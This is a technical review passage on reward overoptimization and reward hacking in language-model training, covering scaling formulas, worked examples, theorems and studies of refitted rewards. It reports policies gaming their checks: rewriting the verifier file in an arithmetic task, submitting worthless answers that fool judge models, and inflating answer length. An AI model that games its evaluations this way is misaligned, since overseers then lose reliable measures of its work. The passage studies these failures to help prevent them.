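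All of these experiments used policies far weaker than frontier models. They don't support the assumption that a reward safe for one model will be safe for a much stronger one.

### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

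√min(log M, K)

They derived it from a simplified problem in which each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a random fraction p of answers make sense for any given prompt. The policy receives the comparisons and then chooses an answer.

The proof sets two limits on the gain, the first of which comes from the KL budget. The starting policy is independent of the rewards, so its answers have average reward. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a policy with a budget of K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). This explains why gold scores initially grow in proportion to d in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula.

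The number of comparisons sets the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The policy has no information about the rewards of other answers, so choosing among them gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared answers make sense for the prompt. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies.

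A policy can also come close to these limits. M comparisons cover every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole set. Picking the highest-ranked answer that makes sense for the prompt gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when M and K are large. A similar method works with noisy labels, but it needs more comparisons before the formula becomes accurate.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They fitted the reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded each reward model's highest average gold score across all values of n. For the smallest reward models, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself.

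This is strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest reward models, log M without the root explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the larger reward models, √log M fitted better when the labels were clean. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

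If the formula is right, adding data is an inefficient way to make more optimization safe. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful KL budget. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by 40%. To double the useful budget, a developer has to roughly square the number of comparisons, for example by going from 1,000 to a million.

The formula is better for judging how the budget should grow than for setting its size. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers uses about 8 nats, and log M passes 8 at about 3,000 comparisons. In the experiment, more data kept helping up to 300,000 comparisons, which would not have happened if log M were the exact limit. The useful budget is therefore probably well below log M. This is consistent with the theory, since many compared answers are irrelevant to a given prompt, but nobody knows the right value of p for a real dataset.

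In the theory, gains level off beyond the limit, but Gao and colleagues saw them fall. The difference comes from how the reward treats answers that nobody compared. The theoretical reward gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data, so an unfamiliar answer gets an average score that the policy can't exploit, whereas a neural network can give it any score. More data raises the best achievable gain, but how much a policy loses by optimizing beyond the limit depends on the network's errors.

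Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealized form of RL that reweights existing answers. They left PPO and human preferences to future work. Their theory also assumes that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on the results of earlier ones, so it doesn't cover a reward fitted alongside a policy, where each comparison depends on what the policy has learned so far.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

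Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Training adjusts the policy until the reward it implies, β log(π/π₀), predicts people's choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. As before, β is the KL coefficient. Overoptimization can still happen, even though there is no frozen reward for the policy to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization occurs with these algorithms. They used DPO and two similar methods to train models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. As the KL divergence increased, the models' win rates rose and then fell. Models with a loose KL constraint often performed best after a quarter of the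 data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found a similar early peak, after 30–40% of the data.

Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, but a parabola in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The curve's exact form probably matters less than the fact that it has a peak.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the comparisons don't determine a single best policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contains two judgments, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy can meet this condition by giving each of them 50%, or by giving almost all its probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged, and splitting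 the rest equally between the first two. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, DPO and the two similar methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. In DPO the same network serves as both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of policy size.

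### Ordinary RLHF as a retraining test

An ordinary RLHF run is close to a retraining test because developers freeze the reward before they start training the policy. In the gold-model experiments, researchers also measure the result by the true reward. Language models, like Tien and colleagues' robots, can therefore exploit a reward even when the reward and policy have not co-adapted.

The main difference from the tests in games is the starting point. A language model starts with behavior that the comparisons cover well, so the true reward can rise before it falls. An agent that starts from random weights may never reach behavior for which the learned reward is accurate.

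As an RLHF run continues, the policy moves away from that favorable starting point. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to this shift. It concludes that standard RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons, if they all come from the starting model.

Repeated rounds of RLHF resemble the retraining tests in games more closely. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and reward models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model, then trained a policy on it with PPO for 6,000 steps.

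They compared three starting points for the policy in each new round. Restarting from the original supervised checkpoint was the most robust. Restarted policies improved from round to round, although the gains became small after the third. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the old policy's weights and its own starting weights worked better, but runs that had overoptimized badly still did not recover.

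In these experiments, a reward shaped by old policies' mistakes was more useful to a restarted policy than to the old policy. Wolf and colleagues attribute the old policy's trouble partly to long training, which made it less random and left it with little variety to learn from. Restarted policies did best when the reward model learned from the comparisons of all rounds. Even when it learned only from the latest policy's answers, they clearly outperformed the first-round policies. This suggests that a reward fitted to one policy's behavior can be useful to another, at least when the new policy starts from a supervised checkpoint.

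The results also complicate a prediction that Gao and colleagues made from their RL formula. They considered a policy that covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is βd log k more than a single reward model would give over the same distance. But the calculation assumes that each stage continues from the previous stage's policy, the approach that did worst for Wolf and colleagues. Their policies had overoptimized before the next round began, whereas the formula is most favorable when each stage is short. They advise developers who carry a policy over to pay particular attention to stopping early.

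## Why a new optimizer finds errors the first policy did not

A learned reward is usually accurate for behavior that resembles its training data. Optimization moves the policy toward whatever behavior scores highest, including behavior that the reward overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in language models. Early in optimization, answers with a high learned reward also tend to be good. As the policy moves away from the reward's training data, superficial features that used to accompany good answers come to dominate the score.

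A new policy can find an error that the first policy missed, either because the new policy optimizes harder or because it starts somewhere else. Both can produce a high learned reward and a low true reward, so they are easy to confuse, but a small calculation distinguishes them.

### A rare answer with the wrong score

Suppose a language model gives a particular bad answer with probability 0.001. That answer has a learned reward of 5 and a true reward of −5, while every other answer scores 0 on both. The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective multiplies the model's original odds of giving the bad answer by exp(5/β), where β is the KL coefficient.

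| Starting probability of the bad answer | β | Probability after training | KL divergence (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 12.9% | 0.51 | −0.65 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 95.7% | 6.4 | −4.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 39% | 0.53 | −2.0 |

With the same starting model, cutting β from 2 to 0.5 takes the bad answer from rare to almost the only one the policy gives. The last row keeps β at 2 but starts with a different model, which is 50 times as likely to give the bad answer. This raises the bad answer's share after optimization from 1.2% to 39%.

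The two policies that moved about half a nat from their starting points also give the bad answer at very different rates, 12.9% and 39%, so a KL limit that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for another. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues more generally that distance from the starting policy can't rank optimizers by vulnerability, because a small change can concentrate probability on a nearby exploit and a large one may lead to behavior that the reward scores correctly.

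Best-of-n selection returns the bad answer whenever at least one of the n samples contains it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 6.2% for 64 samples and 63% for 1,000. With the other starting model, the probability is 96% for 64 samples.

An error in the opposite direction would do little harm. If the learned reward were −5 and the true reward 5, training at a β of 2 would cut the answer's probability from 0.1% to 0.008%. The policy would miss a chance to improve, but its average true reward would fall by less than 0.005. Optimization makes overestimated answers more likely and underestimated ones less likely, so errors that average to zero in the data don't average to zero in the trained policy's answers.

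With a small change, the example also shows the rise and fall in true reward seen in overoptimization. Suppose half of the other answers are better than the rest, with a learned and true reward of 1. The average true reward then rises from 0.49 before training to 0.57 at a β of 2, falls to 0.31 at a β of 1, and reaches −4.1 at a β of 0.5. At first, training mostly makes the good answers more likely, because they are common. The bad answer has a larger learned reward, so it dominates once β is low enough.

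Test data sampled from the first model would hardly reveal the problem, because only about 2 in 1,000 pairs of its answers include the bad one. Nearly 10% of pairs from the second model would include it, and a reward fitted to those comparisons would probably have learned to score it low. The second model is therefore likely to go wrong mainly because its reward was fitted to the first model's answers.

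*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the problem more generally by splitting the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. Lowering β amplifies both exponentially, and the spurious part can come to dominate. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified case in which the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input. It finds that only a certain range of β works, because a lower β concentrates the policy on better outputs but also amplifies the reward's errors. The range narrows when training examples are weighted by an imperfect frozen reward.

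### What a low test error guarantees

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough test error in the learned reward limits how bad the policy optimized against it can be. It also proves that, for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions still allow very bad policies.

In a summary of the paper, its first author Lukas Fluri defines the test error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards on the data distribution, divided by the true reward's range. A policy's regret is 0 if it is the best possible policy under the true reward and 1 if it is the worst. A data distribution is safe if every learned reward with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

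If the data distribution gives every possible behavior some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. Without a KL penalty, it is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · p_min · L

where γ is the discount factor and p_min is the probability of the rarest state and action in the data. The formula is close to the best possible, since no such guarantee can allow an error more than √2 times as large.

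For a single prompt and a single choice of answer, the condition reduces to roughly ε < 0.7 · p_min · L. In the rare-answer example, even if all the other answers count as one, keeping regret below 0.5 requires an average error below 0.035%, but the bad answer alone contributes 0.2%. The requirement is hopeless for real language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, and the rarest therefore has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷.

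The negative result fixes ε first and applies when some policy has regret of at least L and everything it does has a combined probability below ε in the data. A learned reward can then score this policy's behavior so much too high that the policy becomes optimal, match the true reward everywhere else, and still have an average error below ε.

If there are at least 1/ε such policies with no behavior in common, no data distribution is safe. For an ε of 1%, a hundred bad policies are enough. Their probabilities in the data can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them gets 1% or less. Fluri argues that chatbots may well meet this condition, because there are many ways to style an answer to a harmful request, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. Reward data will contain very few harmful answers in any one unusual style.

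A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues' theorem for RLHF shows that comparisons sampled from the reference model are unsafe if, for every prompt, there is some bad answer that the model is sufficiently unlikely to give. In the rare-answer example, the bad answer's learned reward must be 6.9 for its probability to reach 50% if β is 1, and 13.8 if β is 2. A stronger penalty therefore requires a larger error, but the comparisons do little to limit the error's size, because very few pairs include the answer and, however extreme its score, the predicted chance that a person prefers it can't be off by more than 100 percentage points.

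Fluri stresses that all of this is a worst-case analysis. A data distribution counts as unsafe if there is a single misleading reward function, even one that training would never produce. Deep learning often does better than the worst case, and nobody has established how many real RLHF failures these theorems explain. The theorems show that low test error alone doesn't guarantee that a reward is safe to reuse, but they don't predict how often rewards will fail.

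### Why more comparisons may not help

The positive result requires the test error to become very small. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why this may not happen, even with unlimited data. Its argument assumes that the reward network can't represent people's preferences exactly, so fitting it means choosing which inputs it will be accurate on.

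Even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy, a reward model only learns the best available approximation of the correct reward for that policy's answers. Training the policy changes its answers, and a different approximation would usually be best for the new ones. Because the reward model is frozen, its errors on the new answers push later policy updates in the wrong direction. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which a model's inputs change while the correct output for each input stays the same.

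For example, suppose that the true reward of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x², which is highest at 200 words and falls to zero at 400. Suppose also that the reward model can only represent a straight line, and that the starting policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 words. The best-fitting line has a slope of 3, so the learned reward always increases with length. Answers spread evenly between 250 and 350 words would give a slope of −2. Adding a million more answers under 100 words would only make the estimate of 3 more precise.

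Enough comparisons would eventually reveal the rare answer in the earlier example, but this error would remain however many short answers were added, because the fitted line would stay straight. Correcting the error takes a more flexible network or data from longer answers. Developers usually can't tell which kind of error they have, because both can produce a good test score and a bad policy.

In ordinary RLHF, the policy gradually moves away from the data the reward model was trained on, but a fresh policy with random weights may be far from that data at the first step. Training a policy for longer and starting from a different one can therefore both expose the same region where the reward is inaccurate.

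### More training steps and larger models

A "stronger" optimizer may be one that trains for more steps, uses a larger model or has a better algorithm. A policy with a different starting point can also look stronger if it finds an exploit sooner. The evidence differs for each.

The evidence that more optimization finds more reward errors is most consistent for training steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions. A frozen judge model, GPT-4o-mini, set the reward by checking each answer against a list of written criteria. Every 25 steps, the study measured the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that three frontier models all rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy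 peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The HealthBench score was still improving at the end of the run. Longer training therefore makes exploitation more likely only if the reward has errors the policy can reach.

The evidence on model size is more mixed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained policies on nine flawed rewards in traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. These rewards were handwritten, so their errors did not come from gaps in training data. They increased the parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the task. Larger policies often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

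Five of the nine flawed rewards led to policies with low true reward. In four of those cases, behavior changed abruptly at a certain model size. One was a highway task with a reward for average speed, like the one in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments. Only the larger policies learned to stop cars from merging.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding, also from 2022, that policy size made little difference to overoptimization. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists both results and notes that Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. Mahmoud and colleagues have since tested three: 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the weak judge and medical questions, about 39% of newly accepted criteria were wrong at the start for each policy, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points for each. This supports Gao and colleagues' finding, although the reward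 came from a judge model rather than a scalar reward model.

Other results from 2026 are closer to those of Pan and colleagues. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough for direct probing to reveal that they had learned something about how the evaluator worked. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments with a judge that reasoned before judging, the largest policy declined earliest but also reached the highest peak. The larger model was therefore the better choice if the developer stopped training before the decline, but riskier otherwise.

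One explanation that fits most of these results is that model size matters when an exploit takes skill. A policy must control merging cars well to hold them back at the right moments. But almost any language model can write an answer that mentions the right topic and leaves out half of what a criterion asks for, which was a common way to fool Mahmoud and colleagues' judges. A larger model has no particular advantage in finding that kind of exploit. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly by varying the skill an exploit requires while holding everything else fixed.

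If it is right, the results on policy size are less reassuring than they look, because they come mostly from exploits that small models could already carry out. A much stronger model might also use exploits that no model in these experiments could carry out, and the experiments would not reveal them.

Training a policy for more steps also isn't equivalent to giving it more parameters. Pan and colleagues trained Atari agents on a reward that penalized jerky movement too lightly. They list this reward among those that did not cause misalignment, but when they trained one agent on it for longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

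### Better search and different starting points

The algorithm affects which errors a policy can reach. Pan and colleagues gave their traffic policies finer control over acceleration, and the flawed reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the pandemic task, giving policies better information through more infection testing had a similar but smaller effect. Neither change added parameters or training steps.

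A different kind of search can make a larger difference. In the Arctic shipping study, PPO agents trained on some of the rewards usually reached their destinations, while a planner using the same rewards produced routes more than ten times too long. In a case Wahi describes, the optimizer rewrote a model's instructions and left its weights unchanged. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Testing a reward with one optimizer therefore gives limited evidence about how it will work with others.

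The best evidence on starting points comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, using frozen judge models that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never produced such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns they studied.

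Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before RL, varying how often each appeared. In 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, the policy learned to exploit at least one pattern. This happened in none of the control runs without planted patterns, even though they used the most vulnerable judge. This is direct evidence that changing only the initial policy can lead RL to exploit a flaw that was previously harmless.

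They could also predict which flaw the policy would exploit first, using a measure that they call exposure:

exposure = (how often the starting policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

Multiplying this by the 256 answers generated at each training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12 runs. Ranking patterns by the judge's error rate alone gave the right one in 6 runs, and ranking them by how often the starting policy produced each pattern gave the right one in 2.

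The exact formula describes a perfect optimizer, but a real policy can learn only from answers it samples. In the main runs, no pattern took off if it began with fewer than 1.92 rewarded answers per step. Suppose a judge always accepted the bad answer from the rare-answer example. A policy that started with a 0.001 probability of giving that answer would produce only 0.26 rewarded answers per step, so by this standard it would probably not learn the exploit within 300 steps. A policy that started at 0.05 would produce 12.8 per step and probably would learn it.

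Exploitation also depended on whether other answers were rewarded. It never occurred on easy problems, even at exposures up to 9.4. The RL algorithm samples eight answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the others'. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, an exploit has an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight answers the judge accepts, but 0.54 if the judge accepts six. A fresh policy that can't yet do the task is therefore especially vulnerable, because exploits may be its only rewarded answers.

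The influence of the starting point can fade as training continues. In four of the six runs with only two planted patterns, the policy first exploited the pattern it produced more often. In three of those four, it later switched to the one the judge accepted more often. The starting point also matters less in the rare-answer formula as β approaches zero, because the highest-scoring answer ends up with nearly all the probability as long as the starting policy gave it some.

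*SimHack* (2026) reports that in coding tasks a higher initial rate of hacking does not necessarily lead to an earlier onset. This does not directly contradict Lyu and colleagues, because the two studies define onset differently. *SimHack* uses the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks, whereas Lyu and colleagues use a rise of five percentage points, which comes much earlier. The initial hacking rate also does not measure how strongly the rewards favor hacks over honest solutions.

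A new starting policy can also learn slowly without exploiting any error in the reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow if a reward gives nearly the same score to all the answers the starting policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks every answer correctly. In their experiments, training on a perfectly accurate reward with scores close together improved the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. They also trained several Pythia and Llama models on four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the starting policy.

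A reward that worked for one policy may therefore give another too weak a signal to learn from. A weak signal may also delay exploitation of the reward's errors. In the rare-answer example, the variance of the learned reward is about 48 times as high for the second starting model as for the first, so the second gets a much clearer signal toward the bad answer.

### Is it the same failure as overoptimization?

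Sun and van der Schaar discuss reward-model overoptimization in a survey of inverse reinforcement learning for language models, which suggests that inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF share this problem. However, the usual experiments in the two areas differ in several ways.

| | Retraining gap in IRL | Overoptimization in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| How the reward was fitted | Jointly with a policy, over many rounds | Usually once, before policy training |
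| Starting policy | Usually random weights | Usually the model that wrote the compared answers, or a similar one |
| KL restraint | Usually none toward a reference policy | Usually a penalty, though Gao and colleagues mostly left it out |
| What the data cover | The expert's behavior and what the in-loop policy did, often with little recent data on early mistakes | The starting model's answers, with little on what the trained policy will write |
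| How researchers measure failure | True reward of a fresh policy, compared with the in-loop policy or the expert | Fall in the gold score while the learned reward rises |

A fresh policy that scores high on the learned reward and low on the true one has reached behavior that the learned reward overrates, which is the same mechanism as in overoptimization. When the new Arctic agents trained on the linear reward, their true reward rose and then fell, as it does in overoptimization. This can happen without co-adaptation. Tien and colleagues' robots exploited rewards learned without a policy in the loop, as language models do in ordinary RLHF.

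A policy can also exploit a learned reward that is still being trained. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a discriminator as the reward for a language model, warns that the policy can hack this reward if the discriminator learns too slowly. The policy then briefly optimizes an out-of-date reward, much as a policy does after the reward is frozen.

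Co-adaptation changes where the errors are likely to be. In ordinary RLHF, they are mostly in answers that the policy has not yet learned to write. A reward fitted alongside a policy can also be wrong about behavior that the policy gave up long ago. A fresh policy with random weights has to pass through that behavior before it can reach the well-covered part of the data. McKinney and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their HalfCheetah results, though they did not confirm it.

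Which precautions make sense depends on whether a policy starts where the learned reward is wrong or reaches those errors later in training. A KL penalty toward a good starting model, or stopping early, can keep a policy from reaching later errors. Neither helps a policy that starts where the reward is already wrong, and stopping early may prevent it from ever leaving that region. Starting from a competent checkpoint avoids most of the early errors, but the policy can still reach later ones if it trains for long enough.

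Some failures in IRL have no close counterpart in ordinary RLHF. A discriminator may give nearly the same output for all behavior because its policy has caught up with the expert. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a discriminator's reward can also fail in a new environment, because it depends on how often a policy visits each state, which in turn depends on the environment's dynamics. Those dynamics never change when a language model only writes text.

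*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) states that adversarial training alone does not guarantee that the learned reward agrees with the true one. A policy can score well on the learned reward and do the task badly even if it never leaves the states in the data. The reward may reflect which behavior was typical of the expert but not why the expert chose it.

Overoptimization experiments compare a policy with its own earlier versions, while retraining experiments compare a fresh policy with the in-loop policy. A fresh policy can therefore outperform the in-loop policy even after passing its own peak performance. It can also perform much worse than the in-loop policy without exploiting errors in the learned reward.

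Overoptimization is therefore the same failure as the exploitation part of the retraining gap. The rest of the gap comes from rewards that contain too little information, rewards tied to the old environment, and optimizers that can't make use of a reward. The share due to exploitation varies. Exploitation explains the failures of Ibarz and colleagues' new agents in three Atari games, but probably not those of the original PEMIRL code in the Arctic, where the reward was poorly scaled.

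Whether a learned reward can be exploited depends partly on which policies are being compared. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that optimizing one reward is guaranteed not to lower another only if both rank policies in the same order, unless one of the rewards is trivial. An imperfect learned reward can meet that condition for policies near its data and fail it for others, so a successful training run shows only that the reward was good enough for the policies the run passed through.

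## Refitting the reward while the policy trains

Refitting keeps a reward from going out of date by updating it on the policy's latest behavior. GAIL does this with demonstrations, and work on Atari did it with preferences collected during training. Researchers now use the same idea within a single training run of a language model, often updating the reward at every step, whereas iterated RLHF updates it in much longer rounds.

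### The loop and its stabilizers

With demonstrations, training repeats four steps:

1. Sample answers from the current policy.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these answers from the demonstrations.
3. Score the answers with the updated discriminator.
4. Update the policy to raise its scores, usually with a KL penalty.

For a reward learned from preferences, the second step instead fits the reward model to comparisons between the policy's answers. Most of the methods below use the RL algorithm GRPO for the last step. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers that score above the average become more likely.

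If the discriminator learns too slowly, the policy can exploit it. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses several stabilizers to prevent this in R-AIRL, a method that learns to score reasoning from worked solutions to math, science and medical problems. After a warm-up of 250 steps, the discriminator takes three gradient steps for every policy step. It trains on a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches, so it keeps seeing mistakes that the policy has recently stopped making. R-AIRL also clips each token's reward to a fixed range so that one extreme score can't dominate a policy update. Clipping made little difference. Under six clipping settings, a small model solved between 52% and 58% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and it solved 58% without clipping.

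If the discriminator learns too fast, it rejects everything the policy produces with high confidence, and the reward no longer separates better attempts from worse ones. Wu, Brade and colleagues guarded against this when they trained a model to play chords along with a live melody (*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, 2025). For the first 200 steps, they updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the policy's recent average reward from the discriminator passed 1.0, which corresponds to a discriminator output of about 0.63.

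The two schedules are nearly opposite, so no single ratio of discriminator steps to policy steps is correct. The right ratio depends on whether the discriminator or the policy tends to learn faster.

### A length exploit in PARED

The clearest evidence on refitting comes from PARED, a method whose reward is simple enough for a person to read. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduced PARED, which scores an answer from eight features. Two are ratings of the answer's helpfulness and harmlessness by another language model, Gemma 3 27B. Five measure how much of the answer belongs to each of five automatically identified topics. The last is the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

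The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 quantities in all:

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

Here z is the list of 44 quantities, w holds their weights, b is a constant, and the reward is log D. Fitting a logistic regression takes little computation, so PARED can refit the discriminator fully on each new batch of answers, whereas GAIL takes one gradient step at a time. Half of the weight in each refit goes to the initial data (demonstrations and answers from the starting policy). The other half goes to the policy's answers from the last 30 steps and the matching demonstrations, with more weight on recent ones.

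In the main experiment, the policy had to answer the same prompts differently for adults and for children. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for each audience, and each audience had its own discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the demonstrations and then trained it with GRPO for 1,250 steps. They refitted the discriminators throughout in one version and froze them after the first fit in the other.

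Under the frozen reward, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The discriminators' AUC, the chance that they score a random expert answer above a random policy answer, fell to 0.076. They therefore scored the policy's answer higher about 92% of the time, even though the policy had moved far from the demonstrations. With refitting, the average length grew from 553 tokens to 648, and the AUC was about 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

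The exploit worked because length and its square both had positive weights for both audiences. By these weights alone, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the discriminator's odds that an expert wrote it by about 11 for adults and 8 for children. These figures are approximate because products of length with other features also affect the score. The experts' average length did not justify this reward, since the policy was already writing slightly longer answers than the experts near the start of training.

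Wiliński and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the trained policies' answers with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts per audience. They repeated the experiment without the length feature, and again with policies trained directly from the original model, without fine-tuning first. The table gives each policy's win rate, excluding ties.

| Features | Starting policy | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
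|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| With length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone won 79.0% of comparisons, so training on the frozen reward with length undid most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Refitting prevented this, but it made almost no difference once length was removed from the features. Refitting therefore matters when the reward contains something the policy can exploit. Removing the exploitable feature worked about as well as refitting, but a developer has to know which feature to remove, which is easy with eight named features and much harder with a neural reward model.

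The length exploit also depended on the starting policy. When training began from the original model, the frozen reward caused no comparable growth in length, and a direct comparison of the frozen and refitted policies was inconclusive. One likely reason is that the original model gave the discriminator large, real differences to learn, with an AUC of 0.83 at the start of the refitted runs. The AUC for the fine-tuned model was only 0.52, meaning that the discriminator's features hardly distinguished the two sets of answers. Its weights probably reflected small or accidental differences, which the policy then amplified. This resembles the earlier GAIL example of a discriminator frozen after its policy has caught up with the expert.

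The gap between 58.1% and 85.8% is too large to be noise in the judging, though the study doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The reason the refitted policy improved on fine-tuning is less clear. Closer imitation can't be the whole explanation, because its answers ended up further from the demonstrations than they started, measured across all eight features together.

The learned weights also did not always help. Wiliński and colleagues compared PARED with a simpler reward, the average of the two Gemma ratings with no discriminator. Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen model, PARED won 85.8% of comparisons and the simpler reward 73.8%. With Gemma 3 4B as the policy, PARED won 61.8% and the simpler reward 75.9%.

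### Catching a flaw in another reward

A refitted discriminator can also guard against flaws in a separate reward. In VARL, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, developed for tasks with an automatic check, the reward for an answer is

R = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

An answer therefore has to pass the check and look like a demonstration. The hardest test was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returns its solution and the file that checks it, so it can pass by rewriting that file. With the check as the only reward, models cheated more than 96% of the time, whether or not training included a KL penalty. With VARL, models cheated 1% of the time, and the share of puzzles they really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

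Cheating began to spread around step 30 of the VARL run and then fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognize cheating once it became common. The formula for the best discriminator supports this. About 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating. If half of the policy's passing answers cheat, and the discriminator uses only whether an answer cheats, then D is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, for cheating answers and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, for honest ones. An honest answer then gets almost four times the reward.

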